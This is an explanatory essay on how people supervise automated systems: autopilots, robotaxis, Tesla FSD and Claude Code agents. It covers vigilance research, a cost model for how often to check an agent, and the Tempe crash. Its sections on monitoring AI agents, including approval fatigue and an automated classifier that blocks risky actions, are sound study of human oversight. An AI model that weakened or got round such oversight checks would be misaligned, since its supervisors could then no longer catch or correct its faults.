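# Supervising automated systems: watching them, catching their faults and reporting back to developers

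## Why automated systems still have people watching them

Automation transfers a task from a person to a machine or a piece of software, but people still watch much of it. Pilots watch autopilots, control-room operators watch chemical plants and power networks, and programmers watch AI agents, which are programs that run on a language model and carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing what a person formerly did. The same chapter calls for the system to show its user when it has failed and to allow the user to override it, which assumes that a user is available to step in. Anyone who watches an automated system and has to correct it or take over from it is its supervisor, whatever their job title.

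KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* describes the shift of a remote operator, under the pseudonym Yu Fei, when a hailstorm hit Beijing in September 2025. Yu works for Pony.ai, a Chinese company that runs driverless taxis. Emergency software brought the cars to the side of the road, and Yu checked on her screens that each one had stopped safely and telephoned the passengers still inside. Pony.ai's remote operators do not steer, brake or accelerate. They look at the scene and send an instruction, such as to take another route, and the car's software works out the manoeuvre. The cars did what their designers intended in a storm, but Yu still had several hours of tense work.

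Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control, in which a machine does the task while a person sets its goals, watches it and intervenes. They took the term from management, where a supervisor gives orders to subordinates and hears back from them. In *Automation*, Thomas Sheridan divides the person's part into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. In a car under supervisory control, the computer does the steering that a driver would otherwise do, repeatedly detecting drift, turning the wheel and checking the result, while the person occasionally gives it an instruction.

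Trust, reliance and monitoring are easy to confuse. Trust is the belief that a system will do what its user wants. Sheridan ties it to things such as reliability, familiarity and how well a person can understand the machine. Reliance and monitoring are things a person does. Reliance means letting the system act instead of doing the task oneself, and monitoring means looking at what the system is doing or has produced in order to notice faults.

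Operators may have to keep watching an automated system even after they come to trust it. In Sixth Tone's *On the Go*, Wang Juan, a safety operator for the Chinese company Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan, recalls feeling insecure on her first ride. She relaxed after watching the cars slow down behind a truck with protruding cargo and pass it at a sensible moment, but her job was still to sit in the car, watch, and take the wheel in an emergency. With the early Mars rovers, close supervision came from a lack of trust. According to Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, NASA did not fully trust the rovers' software because a failure would have cost so much, so it had a large team of engineers micromanage machines that could have done more alone. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance.

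The distinction also matters when something goes wrong. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* separates people who follow a system's cue without looking at contrary evidence within easy reach from people who know of the contrary evidence and follow the cue anyway. The first group failed to monitor, while the second has too much trust, and asking the second group to look harder would not help.

Supervisors call the most intensive kind of monitoring, where they cannot leave the system alone, "babysitting". The NZ Herald used the word for the work of safety drivers in half-developed self-driving cars. It reported that the transport company Transdev had advertised for someone to operate such a vehicle alone for six to eight hours a day, "able to sit still for long periods of time". Programmers now use the word for supervising their AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell,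 Ghosh and Passi, 2026) quotes a complaint about having to "babysit the outputs".

People who watch automated systems are often looking for glitches, faults that look small and passing, whatever their cause. In a report for NASA, *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) asked whether airline pilots' trouble with cockpit automation was a series of small independent glitches. They drew on conversations, surveys, incident reports and simulator studies, and the complaints they collected included "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?". They concluded that the glitches were symptoms of a deeper problem in how crews and automation worked together. The system acted without an immediate instruction, the pilots had gaps in their understanding of how it worked, and the displays gave them little sense of what it would do next.

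They also suggest why so few of these episodes ended badly. Pilots and airlines made up for the awkward design with cautionary notes, company policies, recipes, and a habit of leaving some features switched off. Many of these were workarounds, local fixes that get the job done without removing the cause of the fault. If that explanation is right, a good safety record is weak evidence that the system no longer needs its supervisors, since their work helped produce the record.

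### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the standard account of how people end up watching automated systems. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She defined an irony as a set of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what people expected.

She begins with the designer's attitude. A designer who thinks of the operator as unreliable and inefficient will try to remove the operator. But designers make errors as well, and theirs can become a major source of operating trouble. Nor can they automate everything. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not think how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks, with little thought given to supporting them. (Later writers have turned this point on the whole discipline: *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects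 that engineers treat human variability as a liability when the training, procedures and automation they prefer would rarely work without it.)

Operators of an automated plant are left to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires practised skill. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with very few adjustments, while inexperienced operators make the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like a beginner when the system fails. The ability to diagnose faults also suffers, because people most easily recall knowledge they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result.

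Operators also need to know what the plant is doing right now. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act fast on an automated plant doesn't have that time. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the job requires more skill than average from an operator who has less.

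Monitoring is difficult, though it looks like the simpler duty. She writes that experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, and somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

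Her more serious irony applies even if the operator pays perfect attention. The plant's owners installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet they ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If its rules are fully specified, the computer applies them faster, and to more variables, than anyone can follow, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgement was too poor to make the decisions, it is hard to see on what grounds the operator should overrule them. She calls the operator's task impossible.

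That last step probably goes too far. An operator can know that the situation is not the one the computer's rules were written for. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024) describes the risk that a system acts correctly according to its model of the world after the world has changed, without detecting the change. A person may notice the change without being able to check the system's calculations. This is a narrower job than verifying the computer's decisions, and it depends on knowledge of the process, which, by the rest of her argument, fades when people only watch.

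How far the argument applies depends on whether the process can stop. Bainbridge says that where shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down, so that nobody has to take over in a hurry. Pony.ai's cars did roughly this in the hail, but an aircraft in flight cannot. For failures that unfold within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, she wants a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she would not build the plant. She also observes that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, so she asks for automatic systems that "fail obviously". Her final irony is that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the greatest spending on training, because the work gives the operator almost no practice.

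The paper draws on other people's studies and a few cases rather than an experiment of its own. In one case, managers at an automated plant had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents in a position paper, which argues that long use of AI weakens the abilities people need to oversee it. Emergency take-over matters less here than in a cockpit, because an agent drafting a report can usually wait while its user reads. But the problem of checking is almost the same, since agents produce intermediate steps faster than their users can meaningfully review them.

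The worry predates 1983. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, found it in a 1951 report on air traffic control that the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited. Fitts and his co-authors urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when they broke down.

### The substitution myth

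That report is better known for its list of eleven statements comparing what people and machines do best. According to the list, people are better at detecting faint sights and sounds, improvising and exercising judgement, while machines are better at responding quickly, doing routine work and calculating. Taken literally, the list implies that each function in a job should go to whichever side does it better. This approach assumes that a function stays the same when a machine takes it over, so that the person keeps the rest of the old job and saves the time that function took.

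This assumption is the "substitution myth", a term that de Winter and Dodou trace to a 1997 chapter by Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) criticise such lists mainly for relying on it (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"). They argue that asking who does what is unproductive because the main effects of automation are qualitative. It transforms how people work, and they have to adapt their skills and routines to it. They would rather designers asked how to make people and automation "get along together".

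Bradshaw and colleagues point out that giving a household robot a chore changes the person's role without removing it, because the person now sets the goal, monitors progress and corrects the robot when it goes astray. *Detecting Occurrences of the “Substitution Myth”* describes a gap in engineers' models, which let them replace a person with a machine but leave out the new work of making sure the machine is working properly. In robotaxis, removing the driver created the job of remote operator. At Pony.ai, operators train for about a month and then typically work under an experienced colleague's supervision for six months. According to KrASIA, one operator, Yu, spends much of the day dealing with seat belts and badly closed doors, which a taxi driver would have handled in passing.

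De Winter and Dodou defend the list. They say that designers do automate what machines do better and that the list predicts this well, whereas talk of partnership between people and machines gives no explicit answer on whether to automate a given function. They also think the charge of substitution is unfair to the 1951 authors, who stressed abilities that only people had. All of this can be true and substitution can still be a myth, because the list helps to predict which tasks will go to the machine, while the critics are describing the job that is left afterwards. De Winter and Dodou themselves accept that automation changes the nature of human work, often in ways designers did not anticipate. Dekker and Woods undermine the habit of counting the machine's share of the old task as time saved. Bradshaw and colleagues do allow that minimising human involvement is a sound aim in some industrial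 manufacturing.

### Who supervises, and what they do

Some supervisors are employed to watch automated systems. When Uber and the British firm Wayve put 15 self-driving taxis on London's streets in September 2026, each had a safety driver inside, according to Bangor University's *Human safety drivers in Uber robotaxis could lose skills*.

Others are users watching their own tools. A programmer using a coding agent wants a finished program, but also has to approve the agent's actions and judge whether each one is safe. Mitchell and colleagues centre their paper on this double role. The programmer was not hired as a supervisor, and the hours spent supervising seldom appear on a timesheet.

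Remote operators, like Yu, watch from another location and usually oversee many machines. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, said in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, but the agents answer calls from the cars and do not follow each journey.

The steps of the work are much the same for all of them, and Wang's job in Wuhan includes most of those steps. She watches the road and the car. When she notices another vehicle forcing its way into the lane, she takes the wheel, which the industry calls a takeover or disengagement. This is one form of intervention, the general word for stopping, correcting or replacing the system. She then records the situation, and Baidu's programmers use the record to change the software.

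Sheridan's six functions don't include that report as a separate step, perhaps because operators in plants and cockpits were seldom in regular touch with the people who wrote the software. When developers update a product all the time, reporting becomes a regular part of the work, and operators must also learn how the changed system behaves. One of Yu's colleagues remembers when a Pony.ai car would stop behind a parked vehicle and wait for guidance. Now the car usually drives around the vehicle, and an operator who still expected the car to wait would be watching for the wrong thing.

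### The benefits that automation is meant to bring

People accept all this work because of the benefits they expect from automation. Employers are swayed most by the promise of needing less labour. Bradshaw and colleagues say that reducing staff is a main motive for research on autonomous machines, since salaries are the largest part of the cost of running most systems that combine people and technology. They give the example of a US Navy programme that hoped to run large ships with smaller crews. Automation is also supposed to reduce errors, because a machine does not tire and does the same thing every time; Sheridan lists accuracy alongside speed and efficiency among the aims of automation. It is also supposed to relieve people of tedious, dirty and dangerous work, an aim that goes back to the Industrial Revolution.

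Supervision reduces each of these benefits. It takes time, so the labour saved is only what remains after setup, checking, correction and dealing with missed faults. Supervisors also make mistakes of their own when they miss a fault or step in wrongly. Their work can be tedious too. Bainbridge thought that monitoring a system without the skill to take over was among the worst jobs, "very boring but very responsible".

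## Deciding how closely to watch a system you trust

How closely someone should watch an automated system depends on how much they trust it, but also on how much damage a fault could do and how quickly, how much effort checking takes, and who gets the blame. A driver may think her car's software is excellent and still never take her eyes off the road, because one mistake could kill somebody. An office worker may check only once a day on a program she considers mediocre, because its mistakes are easy to undo.

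### Watching at someone else's request

A company that trusts its system doesn't always get to decide how closely to watch it. Aurora, an American company that develops self-driving trucks, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in the spring of 2025. About two weeks later its chief executive, Chris Urmson, announced in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (2025) that an observer would sit in the driver's seat. PACCAR, which makes the trucks, had asked for this because its vehicle contained some prototype parts. Urmson wrote that Aurora had run 2.7 million tests and was confident the truck did not need the observer, but had respected the request of a long-standing partner.

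Moving the observer to the front seat changed little. An observer had already ridden in the back on some trips, and the move added no new duties. The software still did all the driving and would pull over by itself if necessary. According to Lockridge (2026), in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*, Aurora said at the time that the observer monitored the trip, could help with a breakdown, and could have sat in any seat.

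Nobody expects such an observer to correct the truck or take over from it, so the observer is not really a supervisor. Someone who never touches the controls cannot prevent a crash, so PACCAR's request can have done little to make the driving itself safer. Transport Topics got no answer from PACCAR about its reasons and inferred, in *Aurora Reverses Course, Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat*, that the two companies disagreed. The evidence is thin, but one likely reason is that PACCAR wanted to avoid blame, since it had built the truck and would have had to answer for a prototype part that failed with nobody aboard.

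Aurora has since begun running trucks without an observer, though PACCAR apparently has not changed its mind. These second-generation trucks, launched in July 2026, are built on another manufacturer's vehicle. FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware* reported that PACCAR and Volvo, another partner, had still not fully approved running without an observer. On some trips a roadside assistance worker may ride in the back, but Aurora says this person is "not there to drive or to supervise the driving". By late October, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*, Urmson was telling shareholders that the trucks hauled freight with nobody behind the wheel, and Aurora expected to have 200 of them by the end of the year.

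Investors, unlike PACCAR, wanted the cab empty. A Morgan Stanley analyst quoted by FreightWaves wrote that carriers, shippers and investors kept naming an empty cab as the benchmark. This gave Aurora a commercial reason to remove the observer, whatever its engineers thought. The trucks had covered nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June, a small number for estimating how often accidents as rare as fatal ones happen.

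The law can also keep a person in the cab for reasons unrelated to driving. US rules require a truck driver who stops on a highway to set out warning triangles around the vehicle, and a truck with no one aboard cannot do that. By late October 2026 the federal trucking regulator had granted an exemption that lets self-driving trucks use warning lights on the cab instead. An association of owner-drivers and several safety groups had opposed it.

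### Two systems in one car

Private drivers have to supervise their cars themselves. Tesla's Autopilot steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead on highways. Full Self-Driving (FSD), first released as a test version, or "Beta", in October 2020, also handles city streets, lane changes and turns. Both are Level 2 systems on the six-level scale that engineers use for driving automation, so the driver must supervise them continuously.

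Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla drivers between February and June 2022 for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*. Of these drivers, 82% had both systems, so most were supervising a mature product and an unfinished one in the same car, with the same duty to watch. With Autopilot, 73 drivers described less workload and 33 described less stress. With FSD Beta, 25 described more workload and 19 described more stress. Drivers compared FSD Beta to a "drunk toddler" and a "teenage student driver", and some talked about babysitting. One reported 43 disengagements on an 11-mile round trip to work, or one every 42 seconds if the trip took half an hour.

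These numbers count only the people who raised a subject in a long conversation, so more than 25 may have found FSD Beta hard work. The sample was also unusual, because Tesla had picked the testers partly for their high safety scores and the researchers recruited them through online owners' groups.

Forty-six people described taking their eyes off the road with Autopilot, which is complacency if the road still needed watching. The researchers found no such pattern with FSD Beta. One driver rated their attention at 200% with FSD Beta and at 80% of normal with Autopilot. Drivers watched more closely when they saw more faults, although a missed fault at highway speed is at least as dangerous as one in town.

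Most of these people watched FSD Beta closely because they did not trust it. Later interviews are more informative about drivers who trust the software but still watch it. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, interviewed 17 FSD users between March and July 2024, after Tesla had replaced the Beta with a release it called "Supervised". Fifteen of them used it at least 90% of the time. One, a software engineer, thought it was "much better than me driving" but had to rebuild trust after every software update, because the update might have changed what the car could do.

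Another driver described intersections where the car behaved the same way on 98 of 100 crossings and then "out of the blue" did something different. That driver has good reason both to trust the car and to watch it. Someone who crosses 20 such intersections a day should expect an odd manoeuvre every two or three days, without knowing at which intersection. The word "babysitting" came up in these interviews as well. A third driver said it was like having "almost 2 sets of drivers", since the driver has to watch the car as well as the traffic.

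Drivers who know where a system tends to fail can save their closest attention for those situations. For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 American drivers, 12 of whom drove Teslas, and collected the rules they had made for themselves. One had learned that the car slows down too late when it leaves a highway for a rural road. Another took control wherever roadworks had left the painted lines running under a concrete barrier, and a third did not use the system among crowds of tourists. Drivers can make such rules only for faults whose cause they recognise. Several could find no cause for "phantom braking", when the car slows suddenly for no visible reason. One driver who could not predict the car's behaviour described always being a hundredth of a second away from grabbing the wheel, and found it exhausting.

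Uncertainty about liability is another reason to watch. Mukherjee and colleagues cite legal scholars who call supervised driving an "awkward middle", where neither negligence law nor product liability law settles how to divide blame between driver and software. One of their interviewees had concluded that "no government, no company, no nothing else will be liable". A driver who cannot tell what a court would decide has reason to watch as though all the blame would be theirs. Perry and Ammari interviewed a woman who cut back on some features after reading that Tesla had blamed a crash on the driver's choice of following distance. She used the same setting herself, because other cars kept cutting in when she left a longer gap.

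Some drivers watch the system to help improve it. Nine of Nordhoff and colleagues' interviewees chose routes for this purpose. One had an app that picked at random from a couple of hundred local addresses, and drove around in the evening looking for situations the car got wrong. Another repeated fixed routes to compare software versions. This was probably a habit of enthusiasts, since only one of Perry and Ammari's 16 drivers described using the button that sends a recording to the engineers.

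Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) describe Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) as still a Level 2 system, so drivers have the same duty to supervise it as before. But the people using it have changed. In 2022, Tesla selected which owners could use it. By 2024, according to one interviewee, anyone could buy it for $99 a month, and several interviewees said they had received no instruction in how to supervise it. The interviews ended in July 2024, and drivers may have to take over less often with the versions Tesla has released since.

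### How programmers watch a coding agent

Interviews depend on drivers' own accounts of how closely they watched, but a coding agent leaves a record of some of what its supervisors do. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* in February 2026. The paper used such records from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software for its user. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings, and users could interrupt it while it worked.

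People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run without any approvals, on "full auto-approve", in about 20% of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

Anthropic's main explanation for the rise in interruptions is that users changed how they watch the agent. A beginner who approves every action can stop each one before it happens, and so seldom needs to interrupt. A user who has turned approvals off can only step in while the agent is running. If this is right, interruptions would rise even if people watched exactly as closely as before, so the rise alone doesn't show that users became more watchful as they gave the agent more freedom.

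The reasons people gave for interrupting give little support to the idea that users grow more watchful. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, which sounds like supervision. But in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in another 14% the user had enough help or wanted to do the next step personally. Anthropic also points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input regardless of who is watching. The study also has a selection problem, because it covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was a very heavy user and may have worked differently from the start.

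Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop is consistent with customers becoming more watchful, since the software improved over those months and the staff figure is per session rather than per turn. It suggests that the number of interventions depends as much on how often the agent needs help as on how carefully people watch it.

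Beginners may also have been watching less than their settings imply. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that users accepted 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, but Anthropic suspects approval fatigue, the habit of accepting requests without reading them. The same population of users rejected 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks. A person who switches from approving single actions to reading plans may give up very little supervision and perhaps gain some.

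Together, the figures are better explained by a change of method. They also show that experienced users were still watching at least some of the time, because they interrupted the agent. It is still unclear whether they paid more attention than beginners. Settling this would require measuring how long each group spends reading the agent's work on tasks of equal difficulty.

Anthropic's other customers, who build their own agents on its models, did not supervise harder work more closely. A person was involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the automated classifier sometimes recorded a person's involvement when there was none. Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step becomes less feasible as the number of steps grows.

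The February figures predate 14 August 2026, when Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action, lets safe ones through and blocks risky ones. It hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Most users will therefore start with the level of supervision that Anthropic chose. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

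### Working out how often to check

Simple arithmetic gives a reasonable first answer to how often someone should check an agent they leave running. Suppose the supervisor checks every T hours and each check costs k. The system develops a fault f times an hour on average, and each fault does damage c for every hour it goes unnoticed.

Checking then costs k/T per hour. A fault can start at any moment between two checks, so on average it lasts for half the interval before the supervisor finds it, and the damage comes to fcT/2 per hour. The total cost per hour is

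k/T + fcT/2

Longer intervals reduce the cost of checking and increase the damage. The total is lowest where the two are equal, at

T = √(2k/(fc))

and the lowest total is √(2kfc).

For example, an office agent handles invoices. Each check takes 2 minutes, the agent makes a mistake once in ten hours, and every hour that a mistake goes unnoticed adds 30 minutes of repair work. Then k is 2 minutes, f is 0.1 per hour and c is 30 minutes per hour, so T is 1.15 hours, or about 69 minutes. The table shows how much time would be lost at other intervals.

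| Time between checks | Checking, minutes per hour | Repair, minutes per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 12.00 | 0.25 | 12.25 |
| 30 minutes | 4.00 | 0.75 | 4.75 |
| 69 minutes | 1.73 | 1.73 | 3.46 |
| 2 hours | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 8 hours | 0.25 | 12.00 | 12.25 |

A supervisor who checks every ten minutes can lose as much time as one who checks once a day. But checking twice as often as is best, or half as often, loses only 25% more time than checking at the best interval. This tolerance is useful because few people know their agent's fault rate accurately. An estimate of that rate that is four times too high or too low makes the interval wrong by a factor of two, which adds the same 25%.

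If the agent's developer halves its fault rate, the best interval between checks grows from 69 to 98 minutes, and the total cost falls by 29%, from 3.46 to 2.45 minutes an hour. The cost is proportional to the square root of the fault rate, because the supervisor checks less often and each remaining mistake lasts longer before anyone finds it. Halving the time a check takes would save the same 29%, so a clear summary of what the agent has done may help the supervisor as much as a better agent.

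The square root also partly explains why people keep watching systems they trust, since a system that is a hundred times more reliable still needs checking a tenth as often, not a hundredth. It also takes time to establish that a system is reliable. If the invoice agent has worked for 30 hours without a mistake, it could still be making one every ten hours on average, because an agent that bad would get through 30 hours without a mistake about one time in twenty.

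### Why driving needs a continuous watch

The same calculation gives a very different answer for a car. Suppose a glance at the road takes one second and the software makes a dangerous mistake once in ten hours, the same error rate as the invoice agent. Suppose also that the mistake becomes a crash after two seconds, and that the harm to the driver is equivalent to losing 1,000 hours, about half a year's work. The best interval between glances is then a fifth of a second, which is shorter than the glance itself, so the driver has to watch all the time.

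Even with better software, occasional checks are not enough. If the system makes one dangerous mistake in 10,000 hours, the formula gives about six seconds between glances, but two in three mistakes would cause a crash before the next glance. The formula assumes that damage builds up steadily, as it does with a backlog of wrong invoices, but a car crash does its damage all at once, and a glance helps only if it falls within the two seconds before.

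The calculation changes when a fault must be caught by a deadline. Each glance takes the same effort and catches the same small share of mistakes, those that began in the previous two seconds. If one glance is worth making, so is the next, until the glances are two seconds apart, which is in effect continuous watching. Otherwise, no glance is worth making. Looking up now and then, as many of the Autopilot drivers described doing, is never the best choice.

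With these invented figures, the break-even point is one dangerous mistake in 2,000 hours. A driver who counted only personal losses would stop watching any car more reliable than that. Other people on the road would object, because they would bear part of the damage. If their injuries make the total loss from a crash ten times as large, the break-even point moves to one mistake in 20,000 hours. A formula for how often to check can't determine whose losses count, so somebody has to decide that before deciding whether a vehicle can run with nobody in the cab.

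### Where the formula misleads

Office work also breaks the assumptions, though less severely, because the fault rate is rarely constant. Suppose half of the invoice agent's mistakes come from new suppliers, who take up a tenth of its time. The supervisor should then check every 31 minutes while the agent deals with new suppliers and every 93 minutes otherwise. This saves only about 11% compared with checking every 69 minutes. Knowing when faults are likely helps much more where they are dangerous and a person can switch the system off beforehand, as the drivers did at roadworks.

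Assuming that every check succeeds causes a bigger error. If each check catches a mistake only half the time, the best interval shortens to 40 minutes and the total loss rises from 3.46 to 6 minutes an hour. Even these figures are optimistic, because the calculation treats checks as independent. A supervisor who misses a wrong account number once may well miss it again.

A check also takes more time than the looking itself, since the supervisor has to leave other work and get back into it afterwards. If this switching adds five minutes to the two spent looking, the best interval between checks is 130 minutes. This is a good argument for an agent that asks for help when it needs it, because the supervisor then has a reason to interrupt other work. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic warns that it may not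 be stopping at the right moments. If the invoice agent promptly reported half of its own mistakes, the effect would be roughly the same as halving its fault rate.

Bainbridge's point about fading knowledge applies here too, because the formula leaves out what a supervisor learns by checking. An interval between checks that is right for this month's invoices may leave nobody able to spot an unusual invoice next year.

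Lastly, even frequent checks can come too late to undo some damage. Most wrong entries in a ledger can be corrected with some work, but a payment to a fraudster may be gone within minutes. Anthropic judged that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample of customers' agents looked irreversible. Sending an email to a client was one example. When so few actions are irreversible, a person can approve each of them in advance and check the rest periodically. The invoice agent's supervisor would approve every payment run and check the bookkeeping about once an hour.

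## Staying attentive when the system rarely fails

Calculations about checking assume that a person who decides to watch a system will keep watching it. For a safety driver, that means looking at the road for hours while the car does nothing wrong. People are bad at this, as psychologists have known since the Second World War.

### The clock test

British airmen hunted German submarines in the Bay of Biscay by watching a radar screen for small blips. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, according to the US National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a research review written with tank crews in mind.

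In Mackworth's experiment, as Noyes describes it, participants watched a clock-like pointer that moved in single steps and had to report the occasional double step. As a session went on, they reported fewer double steps and took longer to report them. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour watch. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, it was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

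The National Academies also report that people catch a smaller share of signals when signals are rare, and a supervisor may go weeks between signals.

People who report less do not necessarily see less. Signal detection theory separates an observer's sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from other events, from the observer's criterion, the amount of evidence needed before reporting one. The usual measure of sensitivity is

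d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of real signals the observer reports, F is the share of other events the observer wrongly reports, and z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Suppose that at the start of a watch someone reports 85% of real signals and raises a false alarm on 5% of other events. Then d′ is 1.04 + 1.64, or 2.68. An hour later the same person reports 75% of signals and raises false alarms on 2.2% of other events, which gives 0.67 + 2.01, again 2.68. The person can still tell the two apart equally well, but wants more evidence before speaking up.

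Many of the experiments fit this pattern, perhaps because participants gradually learn how rare the signals are. Sensitivity itself seems to fall only in very demanding tasks, where signals are faint, events come fast or the observer has to rely on memory. Rest may restore a tired observer's sensitivity, but an observer who has stopped expecting faults probably needs to see more of them.

### Why watching is tiring

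The psychologists Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews concluded that sustained watching is hard mental work and that people find it stressful, though Mackworth's task sounds like a test of boredom.

Poor detection and strain also occurred together in a simulated drive. Participants spent 40 minutes in a partially automated car, watching for hazards the automation might fail to handle. The experimenters varied how fast events came and how uncertain people were about where a hazard would appear. Participants detected fewer hazards when the monitoring was more demanding and as the drive went on. They also reported high workload and stress, much as Tesla drivers did when they described supervising FSD Beta.

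Pilots also have trouble staying attentive, even in a job they know well. In a study by Schooler and Casner, reported by UC Santa Barbara, pilots monitored an automated flight and had to note when the aircraft crossed certain altitudes. They missed 25% of the crossings. When the researchers asked at intervals what they were thinking about, the pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the task up to half the time. They tried to save mind-wandering for quiet moments, but still missed events.

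Sharpe (2025) argues in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect sustained attention is impossible for people. That is probably right, but how far people fall short can vary widely. The National Academies describe experiments in which participants watched between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours with little or no decline in performance, although they missed many signals throughout. Other researchers gave people several hundred practice trials, until the task took almost no effort, and performance then held steady for a whole session. This kind of practice requires a signal that always looks the same, as a radar blip may, but a self-driving car's mistakes vary.

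### Reliable automation and divided attention

Most supervisors have other work to do while they watch. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published an experiment in which people did several flight tasks at once, with automation handling one of them. Participants had to notice when the automation failed. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others.

After about 20 minutes, the people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or variable. Fatigue doesn't easily explain this, because it should also have affected people with a single task. More likely, people with several tasks shifted their attention away from the automated one when it seemed not to need watching, and variable reliability gave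 them a reason to keep checking it.

Parasuraman and colleagues call people complacent when they monitor a system less than its fault rate and the stakes warrant. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed fault does not prove complacency. People with three tasks have to divide their time, and even an ideal monitor would look at a reliable machine only now and then. If an ideal monitor checks a gauge every 20 seconds and each fault shows for 10 seconds, they will miss half the faults. To show complacency, an experimenter has to work out how often an ideal monitor would look and then find that the participant looked less often.

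They also disliked the word because it blames the operator. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they write that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to apply a test for complacency to a flight simulation. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, so that an experimenter can compare a participant with the ideal. In this simulation the ideal was the same however reliable the automation was. In data from earlier experiments, people whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored in a way that incurred a higher penalty. This does not prove complacency, because the penalty can come from looking too often, which wastes attention, as well as from looking too seldom, which misses faults.

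### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Uber trained its operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, and to take over in an emergency. Federal investigators reconstructed the trip from the car's data, its cameras and Vasquez's phone records for the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). (The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, which looks for the causes of accidents and does not assign legal blame.)

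Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. The final glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five. She started to turn the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

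The software registered something in the road 5.6 seconds before the impact. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It switched its classification several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each switch erased the record of where she had been, so it could not predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it identified an emergency. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second at that point, in case the alarm was false, and to leave a real emergency to the operator. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

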